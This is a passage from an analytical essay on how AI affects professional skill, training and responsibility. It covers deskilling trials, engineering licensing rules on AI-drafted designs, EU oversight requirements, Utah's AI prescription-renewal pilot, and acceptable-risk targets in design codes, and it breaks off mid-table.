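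The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, detection should have returned to at least 28% with the AI on. Detection stayed below that, although the gap could be due to chance. The software may have done little for these doctors, they may have become less attentive even with its help, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

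In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when AI reliably handles one part of the examination, doctors may shift their effort to other parts. The Polish team replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

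| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant difference between either group's first and final results. It could have missed a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill.

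Doctors in a three-year Japanese study kept improving at colonoscopies without AI. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, reports that examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients examined with AI may also have differed from those examined without it.

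### What airline pilots keep and lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In the hardest condition, the pilots had to work out for themselves where they were and where to go next.

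The pilots described in *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman 2015) could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". The lesson in NASA training slides is that well-learned hand-eye skills last, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice.

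The simulator tests compared different skills but did not test the same pilots before they used automation, so the thinking tasks may always have been difficult for them. If the NASA slides are right, engineers have more to worry about than pilots, because almost all design work consists of thinking tasks.

### Learning with AI from the start

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known trial of people learning a professional skill with AI. The researchers asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half the developers, chosen at random, were given an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

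Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to InfoQ (2026). They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical developer with AI ran into one error, while the typical developer without it ran into three and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

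| How they used AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
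| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. Copying out the AI's code by hand was not noticeably better than pasting it, which suggests that people learn from working to understand the code, not from typing it. The developers also had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job, and the exercise lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they tested, because users have even less to do with agents.

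*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together other trials, which have produced mixed results. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. The tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI also harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, however, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

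Research published since the Trio trial suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on whether people still do their own reasoning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, linked weaker learning to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except among people who had reached elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI differently, or they may keep improving whether or not they rely on it.

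### Calculators and skills that nobody needs

People had similar worries about calculators, but the evidence mostly contradicted them. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. However, the earlier review, by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart in 1986, found that sustained calculator use seemed to harm basic skills in the fourth grade. American children are about nine in that grade and still learning arithmetic, so this exception fits the distinction between keeping a skill and acquiring one.

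Margondai and colleagues hypothesise that AI might differ from calculators because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while a language model can also compose and reason. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate.

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose doctors detect adenomas at a rate 8 percentage points higher with AI, about the average gain in 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, but 6 points lower without it once they are used to it. Patients then benefit overall if the hospital uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstated the gains because doctors in the comparison groups had lost skill. If AI adds only 2 points to the doctors' original detection rate, the hospital has to use it in more than 75% of examinations for patients to benefit overall.

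Engineers gave up the slide rule without much harm, but using it had incidentally trained them to estimate the size of every result, because a slide rule gives the digits of an answer without the decimal point. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), Petroski worried that engineers who grew up with computers would lose this feel for magnitudes. A firm can safely let a skill lapse if the machine is reliably available and the skill doesn't support another one that people still need.

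### Skills needed for checking

Shen and Tamkin think that supervising AI-written code depends less on remembering how to write each command than on finding errors, reading code and understanding the principles behind it. The largest loss in their trial was in one of these last three skills.

An engineer checking a retaining wall can leave the detailed arithmetic to software, but she has to know how the result should change when the inputs do. For dry soil of the same kind, the push on a wall grows with the square of the wall's height. If the push is 48 kilonewtons per metre on a 4-metre wall, it should be 108 on a 6-metre wall. An engineer who knows this will question a report that gives 72, which is what simple proportion would give.

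Rustell believes that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI-generated design. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. In the Trio trial, the two developers who let AI write their code and then questioned it scored highest on the quiz, so people may be able to learn some of what they need by studying finished work. But two people are too few to settle the question, and a quiz on code doesn't test whether an engineer would notice that a design had left out the water table.

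### Fewer jobs for beginners

Graduates can't learn on the job if nobody hires them, and Fan cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in the first version of their study (August 2025) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, and that senior employment barely changed.

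Rising interest rates and technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic may also explain the decline in junior hiring relative to senior hiring. From 2022, US tax rules also made firms spread deductions for software development over several years. The decline began when chatbots could do far less than they can now, which is evidence against AI as the only cause. Comparing young and older workers at the same firm removes shocks that affect both equally. But a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and that hurts beginners most. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should keep falling relative to senior hiring as agents improve, even when interest rates fall.

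We have no comparable evidence for civil or structural engineers, but AI could weaken a firm's reasons to train them. Suppose a graduate costs £45,000 a year, including her supervisor's time, and does drafting and checking worth £40,000. Training her for four years costs the firm a net £20,000. If AI can do the same work for £5,000 a year, her work is worth only that much to the firm, and the net cost of training her rises to £160,000. A firm that expects to earn £60,000 from her before a competitor hires her away would train her in the first case but not in the second.

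If every firm reasons this way, the profession will run short of experienced engineers in ten or fifteen years. AI may be able to do their work by then, which would make the shortage matter less. But if it can't, firms won't be able to produce engineers with a decade of experience at short notice. AI might also give firms a reason to keep hiring graduates by making them useful sooner, as it did with the less experienced Norwegian doctors.

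### Proposals for training

Rustell suggests that graduates do manual checks before they see the AI's answer. Trials with doctors gave little evidence that this improves the decision at hand, but it may still help graduates learn. The Trio trial offers some indirect support for this, since the developers without AI made more errors, fixed them and learned more. Graduates wouldn't have to check every design by hand. At 40 hours a wall, designing 20 walls manually would take one graduate about half a year, which is a large expense for a firm but much smaller than the cost of designing all 2,000 that way.

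He also suggests asking junior engineers to explain why an AI's output is correct. The better learners in the Trio trial did something similar, but a beginner may not know enough to give a useful explanation. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students given only prompts to reflect were less likely to revise their work than students given direct advice, and that a mixture of the two worked best.

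The evidence is stronger for changing what the AI provides. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to hints or full solutions, so the students' habits can't explain the difference between the groups. In another trial in Fan's review, 968 people practised empathetic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. An engineering firm could set up its assistant similarly, so that a graduate sizes a beam first and the AI then identifies which assumption to recheck.

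Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off for experienced staff, and separate records of how well they do with and without it. Nobody has shown how much of this practice staff need. The records would at least let a hospital notice a decline in doctors' unaided skill, which it could easily miss if it measured only doctors and AI together.

Firms could also use old projects to give engineers feedback they rarely get on site. A graduate could study the photographs and borehole logs from 100 past sites, estimate the chance of hidden water at each, and then see what the contractor found. If half of the sites were wet, she would see 50 examples in a few days, more than most engineers see in a career. Her supervisor would have to remind her that only one real site in fifty is wet, or she would order too many boreholes.

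## Responsibility and the engineer's seal

In the United States, an engineering graduate usually works under experienced engineers for about four years and passes two exams before a state board will license her. She can then seal drawings and reports to attest that she was in responsible charge of the work. If the work is negligent, the board can discipline her or take away her licence, and people it harmed can sue.

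The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets the requirement of direct control and personal supervision strictly. The engineer must be involved from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she took no part in developing them. So an engineer who receives a complete wall design from an AI system, reads it closely and seals it may not have been in responsible charge, even if she found every mistake.

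Two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell in 1981 and killed 114 people. The original plans hung both walkways from the same rods. The steel fabricator instead hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could carry that load. Missouri revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers, including its head, who had sealed the plans and left the detailed work to others. The seal identified who was responsible for the structure but did not ensure that anyone checked the connections.

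### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on mostly hypothetical cases. These opinions have no legal force, but engineers use them as guidance. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client asks an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", for a report on a chemical contaminant and for plans to modify the groundwater infrastructure at a site. Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts has retired. Engineer A therefore uses unfamiliar AI software to produce both documents.

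| | Report | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | A first draft, after a few refining prompts | Basic layouts and technical specifications |
| How Engineer A checked it | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied phrases and edited the wording | Looked over it quickly and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client found | Small problems of grammar and clarity, and what read like two different authors | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |

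The board concluded that Engineer A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the draft thoroughly, which kept the report under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had left out technical citations and had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission, which the board considered equivalent to publishing it.

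On the plans, the board objected that Engineer A had sealed them without being in responsible charge of them. It did not object to the AI tool itself, which it compared to an intern. An engineer should give either one guidelines and constraints, challenge what comes back, and accept it only once she understands it.

Third, the board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, just as with other design software. This is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, where it argued that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under an engineer's duty to credit other people's work. The board ended by advising engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

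The verdict on the report also seems to conflict with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, since the AI wrote the draft and Engineer A mostly reviewed it. The two may be compatible because Engineer A had followed the site for over a year, gathered the information and guided the drafting. On that reading, responsible charge depends more on involvement in the problem than on who writes the first draft. An engineer who visits the site of a retaining wall, sets the loads and questions the AI's options would qualify, but one who only sees designs just before they are issued would not.

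The board drew on a 1990 opinion about computer-aided drafting and design, Case 90-6. NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, as that opinion is titled, allowed engineers to seal drawings made with such systems but warned that the systems could become "a crutch or substitute for judgement", and mentioned AI as the next development. In a later case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that people who had never designed a highway could do so by clicking a mouse. The board found it unethical to offer design services on that basis.

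### Whether an engineer must be able to do the work without AI

Licensing boards can take away a licence, so their rules matter more to an engineer than NSPE's opinions do. In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set an unusually demanding standard in its guidelines on AI. An engineer who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She must also use only data she has verified as accurate and complete. Rustell's engineer would find this difficult, because nobody can verify everything about the ground.

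The reproduction rule has a sensible purpose, because someone who could have done the work herself is more likely to notice when it is wrong. The rule requires only the ability to redo the work, so a firm that designs 2,000 walls a year with AI doesn't have to design them all again by hand.

The rule could survive even designs that no person could produce unaided. Suppose an AI system compares 10 million layouts for a steel roof and recommends one that weighs 8% less than the usual design. An engineer who spent a minute on each layout would need more than 80 years of full-time work to repeat the comparison, but she could analyse the recommended layout in a day or so with ordinary structural software. She would then know that the roof was strong enough. She would not know whether it was the lightest possible, but only its strength affects public safety.

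The rule forbids the roof if "reproducing the output" means being able to arrive at the same design without AI, but allows it if the phrase means being able to show independently that the design works. The guidelines don't specify which meaning applies. They require the engineer to be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them.

Some designs would be difficult even under the looser reading. Suppose a neural network controls the dampers that steady a tall building in the wind. An engineer can test the network in thousands of simulated storms, but she can't work out its response from the usual equations. Whether she may seal the design then depends on whether the board accepts tests as a form of reproduction.

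NSPE's board has already relaxed its standard for sealing other people's work. In 1986 it considered a chief engineer who had sealed his staff's plans without reviewing them in detail, because his firm had too many projects. The board found this unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that engineers would have had to do every task themselves. Many engineers objected that nobody worked that way. In Case 90-6 the board accepted that engineers could seal other people's work after checking it "in some detail", because a code of ethics must not impose an impossible standard.

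If AI designs become clearly better than unaided ones, North Carolina's rule will probably change in the same way and last as a requirement that engineers be able to verify a design. The precedent is imperfect because the chief engineer's staff were trained people who could answer his questions, and several had their own licences. There is also a case for the stricter reading, because it would give firms a reason to keep teaching graduates to design without AI.

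### Rules in Newfoundland, New Jersey and the courts

PEGNL, the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, chose verification from the start. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), approved in May, requires engineers to independently verify AI outputs by "traditional methods or professional judgment". They can therefore use a design that they could not have produced. They must disclose AI's role where it materially influences the work, and they can't blame the software in their defence in disciplinary proceedings.

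PEGNL also expects engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers. It concedes that fully verifying a tool "may not be practical" for most systems built on language models, and expects closer human review to compensate. This relies heavily on the reviewer, whose attention tends to fall as the tool's errors become rare. Because "professional judgment" counts as verification, an engineer who skims a design could claim to have verified it. PEGNL also requires engineers to keep records of each validation step, which would make that claim harder to defend.

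*A4731* (2026), a New Jersey Assembly bill, would have a state agency write a model policy on generative AI. The boards that license engineers, doctors, pharmacists and other professionals would each adopt it with changes to suit their profession. Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, reported in early October 2026 that the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee and that neither chamber had passed it.

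The bill defines generative AI partly as technology that produces output "with limited or no human oversight". Mondaq points out that the phrase could refer to how the system generates an answer or to how a professional uses it. In the second case, an engineer who closely supervised her AI tool might fall outside the policy.

Courts have taken a narrower approach with lawyers, some of whom have filed documents citing cases that an AI system made up. Since June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida must affirm that the legal authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule applies however the signer produced the document, and an opponent can check compliance by looking up the cases. A comparable rule for a retaining wall might require the engineer to affirm that boreholes had confirmed the groundwater level. That would be much easier to check than whether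 she had exercised judgement, but the rule would cover only the dangers its drafters had foreseen.

| Rule | What the professional must do | Disclosure of AI use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Direct the work and check it thoroughly | Advised, but not required unless the contract says so | Advisory opinion |
| North Carolina | Be able to reproduce the output without AI | Not addressed | Approved July 2025 |
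| Newfoundland and Labrador | Verify the output independently | Required where AI materially influences the work | Approved May 2026 |
| New Jersey, A4731 | For the agency and boards to decide | For the agency and boards to decide | Pending in committee |
| Florida court filings | Affirm that cited authorities exist and that citations are accurate | Not required by this rule | In force since June 2026 |

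### Article 14 and whether people can do what it expects

The European Union's AI Act places much of the duty on the companies that supply AI systems. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires these companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

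These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts

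According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the same regulation removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. Software that designs retaining walls probably falls outside those rules too, because the infrastructure category covers systems that help run roads and utilities.

Green (2021; final version 2022) surveyed 41 oversight policies, as mentioned earlier, and found people mostly unable to do what the policies required. Some policies prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required a person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green also argued that the policies do harm, because having a person present makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and lets agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for it.

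Much of Green's evidence concerned older, simpler systems, but newer medical trials support his argument for cases where a person and a machine have the same information. Legislators still rely on human review, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then review and approve the plan. Article 14 could accommodate part of this, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could read that as requiring a supplier to plant errors in a trial and report how many the overseers catch. Enabling people to remain aware of automation bias is a much weaker test, since people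 can know about the bias and still have it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person has little control over what the machine does but is the closest human when it fails.

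One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed human error. But the designers had not given the operators a direct reading of the water level, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the part that set off the accident.

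Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had left her alone to monitor a system that rarely required her to intervene.

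An engineer could end up in a similar position. In the earlier example of a firm that went from 100 designs a year to 2,000, the errors its reviewer missed rose from one a year to six, even though she read every design. If she seals them all, she has to answer for six times as many faulty designs while deciding less of what goes into each one.

The rule of responsible charge should prevent this, because it allows an engineer to seal only work that she controls. Uber's driver had no comparable rule to invoke. But the protection depends on the engineer's freedom to refuse. An engineer whose employer expects her to seal eight designs a day may find it hard to refuse, particularly if the designs are nearly always right.

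### Whether responsibility requires a person's judgement

People often move from the need for responsibility to the need for human judgement. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Someone must answer for a decision that could seriously harm people.
2. Only a person can answer for it, because a machine can't lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison.
3. It is unfair to make anyone answer for a decision that they had no chance to judge.
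4. So a person must judge every such decision.

The third premise usually goes unstated, but the argument depends on it. Without it, a firm could satisfy the first two by paying someone to take the blame, the arrangement Elish warns about.

The first premise is hard to reject, but "answer for" covers several duties. After a wall collapses, someone has to explain what happened, compensate the victims, accept any punishment and keep it from happening again. The same person doesn't have to do all of this. An insurer can pay the victims, the engineer can explain the collapse, and the software company can fix the fault.

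The second premise is true of prison but not of compensation, because a company can pay damages and also lose its permission to trade. The third is persuasive when the consequence is punishment or disgrace, but weaker when it is having to pay damages. Employers already pay for their employees' mistakes without having judged each decision, and few people consider that unfair.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for every individual decision, because people can judge a whole class of cases at once. In much of the United States, a homeowner may build a garden retaining wall up to 4 feet high without a permit or an engineer, because the people who wrote the building code judged that the risk from such walls was small enough.

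Much engineering work needs no seal. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from the licensing requirement, so cars and washing machines are sold without one. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer is responsible. The engineers still exercise a great deal of judgement because the company needs good brakes, even though the law doesn't require a named person to approve them.

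### Making a company or an insurer answer

Legislators are considering ways to make companies responsible for what their AI systems tell people. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a bill, A5607, that would make a chatbot's provider liable for any injury a user suffers from using it, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The bill was in committee after a hearing in October 2026. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability For Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, describes a bill meant to reserve professional advice for humans. It would let people sue a chatbot's operator over advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the operator had disclosed that the adviser was a machine.

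If a company has to pay for every failure, it can work out whether an engineer's judgement is worth buying. If a failed wall costs £2 million and an engineer's review costs £400, the review is worth buying when it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.02 percentage points.

| | Current AI system | Better AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Walls that fail without review | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Walls that fail with review | 0.1% | 0.005% |
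| Expected loss that review prevents, per wall | £4,000 | £100 |
| Cost of review, per wall | £400 | £400 |

With the current system, the company or its insurer would insist on the engineer's review. With the better one, the company would save money by dropping the review, even though it would still prevent half of the failures. Someone is responsible for the walls with either system, so the need for someone to be responsible doesn't determine whether the engineer is needed.

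This approach has limits. Money does not make up for a death, and a bankrupt company can't pay. An insurer also needs a history of claims to set a price, and a badly drained wall may stand for decades before it fails and leads to a claim.

Shared errors are a further problem. If each of 2,000 walls has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the insurer can expect about two failures, costing £4 million. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that a single software flaw brings down all 2,000, the average cost is still £4 million, but the insurer could face a £4 billion bill. It might refuse to cover that risk, or insist on a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the software's. An engineer could then be worth more to the insurer than the average failure rate suggests.

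### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can make a medical decision without a doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited period if the agency regulating the profession also signs the agreement. Under the first such agreement for prescriptions, Doctronic's AI system renews medicines that a clinician has already prescribed.

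Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The patient pays $4 and answers questions online. The system then either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can act alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

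Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after it began, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

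TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Referred the case to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87 thought the referral was overcautious |

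Without review, about 65 patients in 1,000 would have received a renewal that a physician thought needed more information. That information might have confirmed the renewal, so the figure is not a count of patients who would have come to harm. But the physicians may also have missed problems, because they relied on what the AI had gathered. The published figures include no comparison with ordinary practice, in which a busy doctor may renew a prescription after a glance.

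The planned checks are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, the first 250 reviews have only a 22% chance of including one. The next 10,000 renewals would contain about ten such mistakes, and a 10% sample would include about one of them.

It is also uncertain who would be responsible for those mistakes. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But insurance pays only if somebody is liable, and Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget cites, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient.

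Despite these questions, Utah has extended the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. The scheme is a partial counterexample to the claim that a person must judge every serious decision. People chose the medicines, the rules for referral and the size of the sample, so human judgement still shapes each renewal even if no physician looks at it. The renewals are also low-risk by design, and a clinician made the original diagnosis, so the pilot is weak evidence about decisions such as where to drill for groundwater.

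### Whether the required person makes decisions better

A law that requires a professional's involvement can be justified even if she doesn't make the work more accurate. Clients may want someone who can explain the design to them, and an engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to resist an employer who wants to cut corners. But legislators usually defend licensing on the grounds that it improves safety. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing reported that most research had found no improvement in quality or safety, though it dealt mainly with occupations other than engineering. In Case 24-2, the client, not the licensed engineer, noticed that safety features were missing.

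Personal responsibility could improve accuracy by making people check more carefully. In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking at a tenth of the value of a correct decision stops checking once the machine is right 90% of the time. If the risk to her licence makes a correct decision worth five times as much to her, she keeps checking until the machine is right 98% of the time. Fear of losing her licence may also lead her to order unnecessary boreholes, and it can't help her notice a danger she has no way of seeing.

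Licensing boards could measure how much an engineer's review improves a design before it is sealed. North Carolina already tells engineers to keep detailed records of the inputs and outputs of their AI tools. If engineers also recorded each change they made before sealing, and whether a later check or the finished structure showed the change was correct, a board could compare the errors they corrected with the ones they introduced. Utah could assess physicians' reviews in a similar way, and more quickly, by following up the patients whose renewals the physicians questioned and counting how often the extra information changed the treatment.

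## Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even if a licensing board measured how many failures an engineer's review prevents, it would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. Many people who expect machines to take over technical analysis think people will keep making such decisions. Schneier separates questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions about the right thing to do, such as what a country's immigration policy should be. He expects AI to surpass people on questions of fact. He sees no single right answer where values conflict, so he thinks people will probably keep making those choices, while machines apply the agreed rules and refer hard cases back to people.

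Rustell makes a similar distinction in engineering. He assumes that trading cost against safety requires values and that AI has none. He adds that AI "can't weigh what matters, only what can be quantified", which is a claim about ability that could prove false as machines improve. Both writers also assume that someone can separate the facts in a decision from the values.

### How design codes set a target

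Acceptable risk is the chance of harm that people are willing to live with, given what it would cost to reduce it. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that this chance can't be zero, because absolute safety would take infinite resources.

Structural engineers express the target as a maximum chance of failure, P, or as a reliability index, β. JCSS's *Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, defines the index using the inverse of the normal distribution:

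β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

A β of 3.7 means a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and 4.2 means about 1 in 100,000. JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes these maximum chances of failure in any one year:

| Cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences (silos, masts) | Moderate consequences (offices, flats) | Large consequences (main bridges, hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
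| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The targets get stricter as safety gets cheaper because the committee derived them by comparing costs with benefits. If a wall's collapse would cost £2 million, cutting the yearly chance of collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 saves an average of £180 a year. That justifies a few hundred pounds' worth of steel, but not £50,000 of piling. The committee acknowledges that the best level of safety becomes more controversial when people may die, because someone then has to decide how much to spend per life saved.

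Designers rarely see the reasoning about what risk is acceptable. Vrouwenvelder writes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most codes don't deal directly with the acceptance of risk. Code writers sort structures by the consequences of failure, choose a minimum reliability for each class, and translate it into partial factors, which are margins on loads and strengths. An engineer who multiplies a load by 1.5 because the code requires it is applying the code writers' decision about acceptable risk.

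The committee's targets also exclude failures due to human error or ignorance, such as not knowing about water in the ground. A target of 1 in 100,000 a year allows about one wall in 2,000 to fail over 50 years. In the earlier example, unnoticed water would bring down one wall in 50. Better information about the ground would therefore save far more of those walls than a stricter target.

Dutch flood law sets its target more openly. According to ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, the country set limits for 234 stretches of flood defence. Everyone behind the main defences is entitled to protection that keeps their yearly chance of dying in a flood to no more than 1 in 100,000. A flood in a small, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dykes) might kill one person in ten, so if nobody could evacuate, the yearly chance of a flood there must be no more than 1 in 10,000. A stricter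 limit applies where a cost-benefit analysis justifies it.

Experts did these calculations, but the House of Representatives passed the bill containing the standards in July 2016 (Delta Programme, *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives*, 2016). ENW calls the standards the result of a political process, but adds that in many cases politicians adopted the calculated results.

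### A higher flood wall

Suppose a town planning a flood wall could spend £15 million more to make it higher. A flood would do £60 million of damage. The higher wall would cut the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, so the expected yearly loss would fall by £0.9 million, from £1.2 million to £0.3 million.

The town would pay now and benefit later, so it needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future money. At a rate r, a saving of S every year for ever is worth this much today:

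S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + S/(1 + r)³ + … = S/r

At a discount rate of 3%, the saving is worth £30 million, twice the extra cost. At 7% it is worth about £13 million, less than the extra cost, so the town should build the lower wall. Two engineers who agree about how the river will behave can still disagree about the wall if one thinks the right rate is above 6% and the other thinks it is below.

Governments have used rates on both sides of that line:

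| Rate | Who has used it | Value of the saving | Gain or loss after paying £15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
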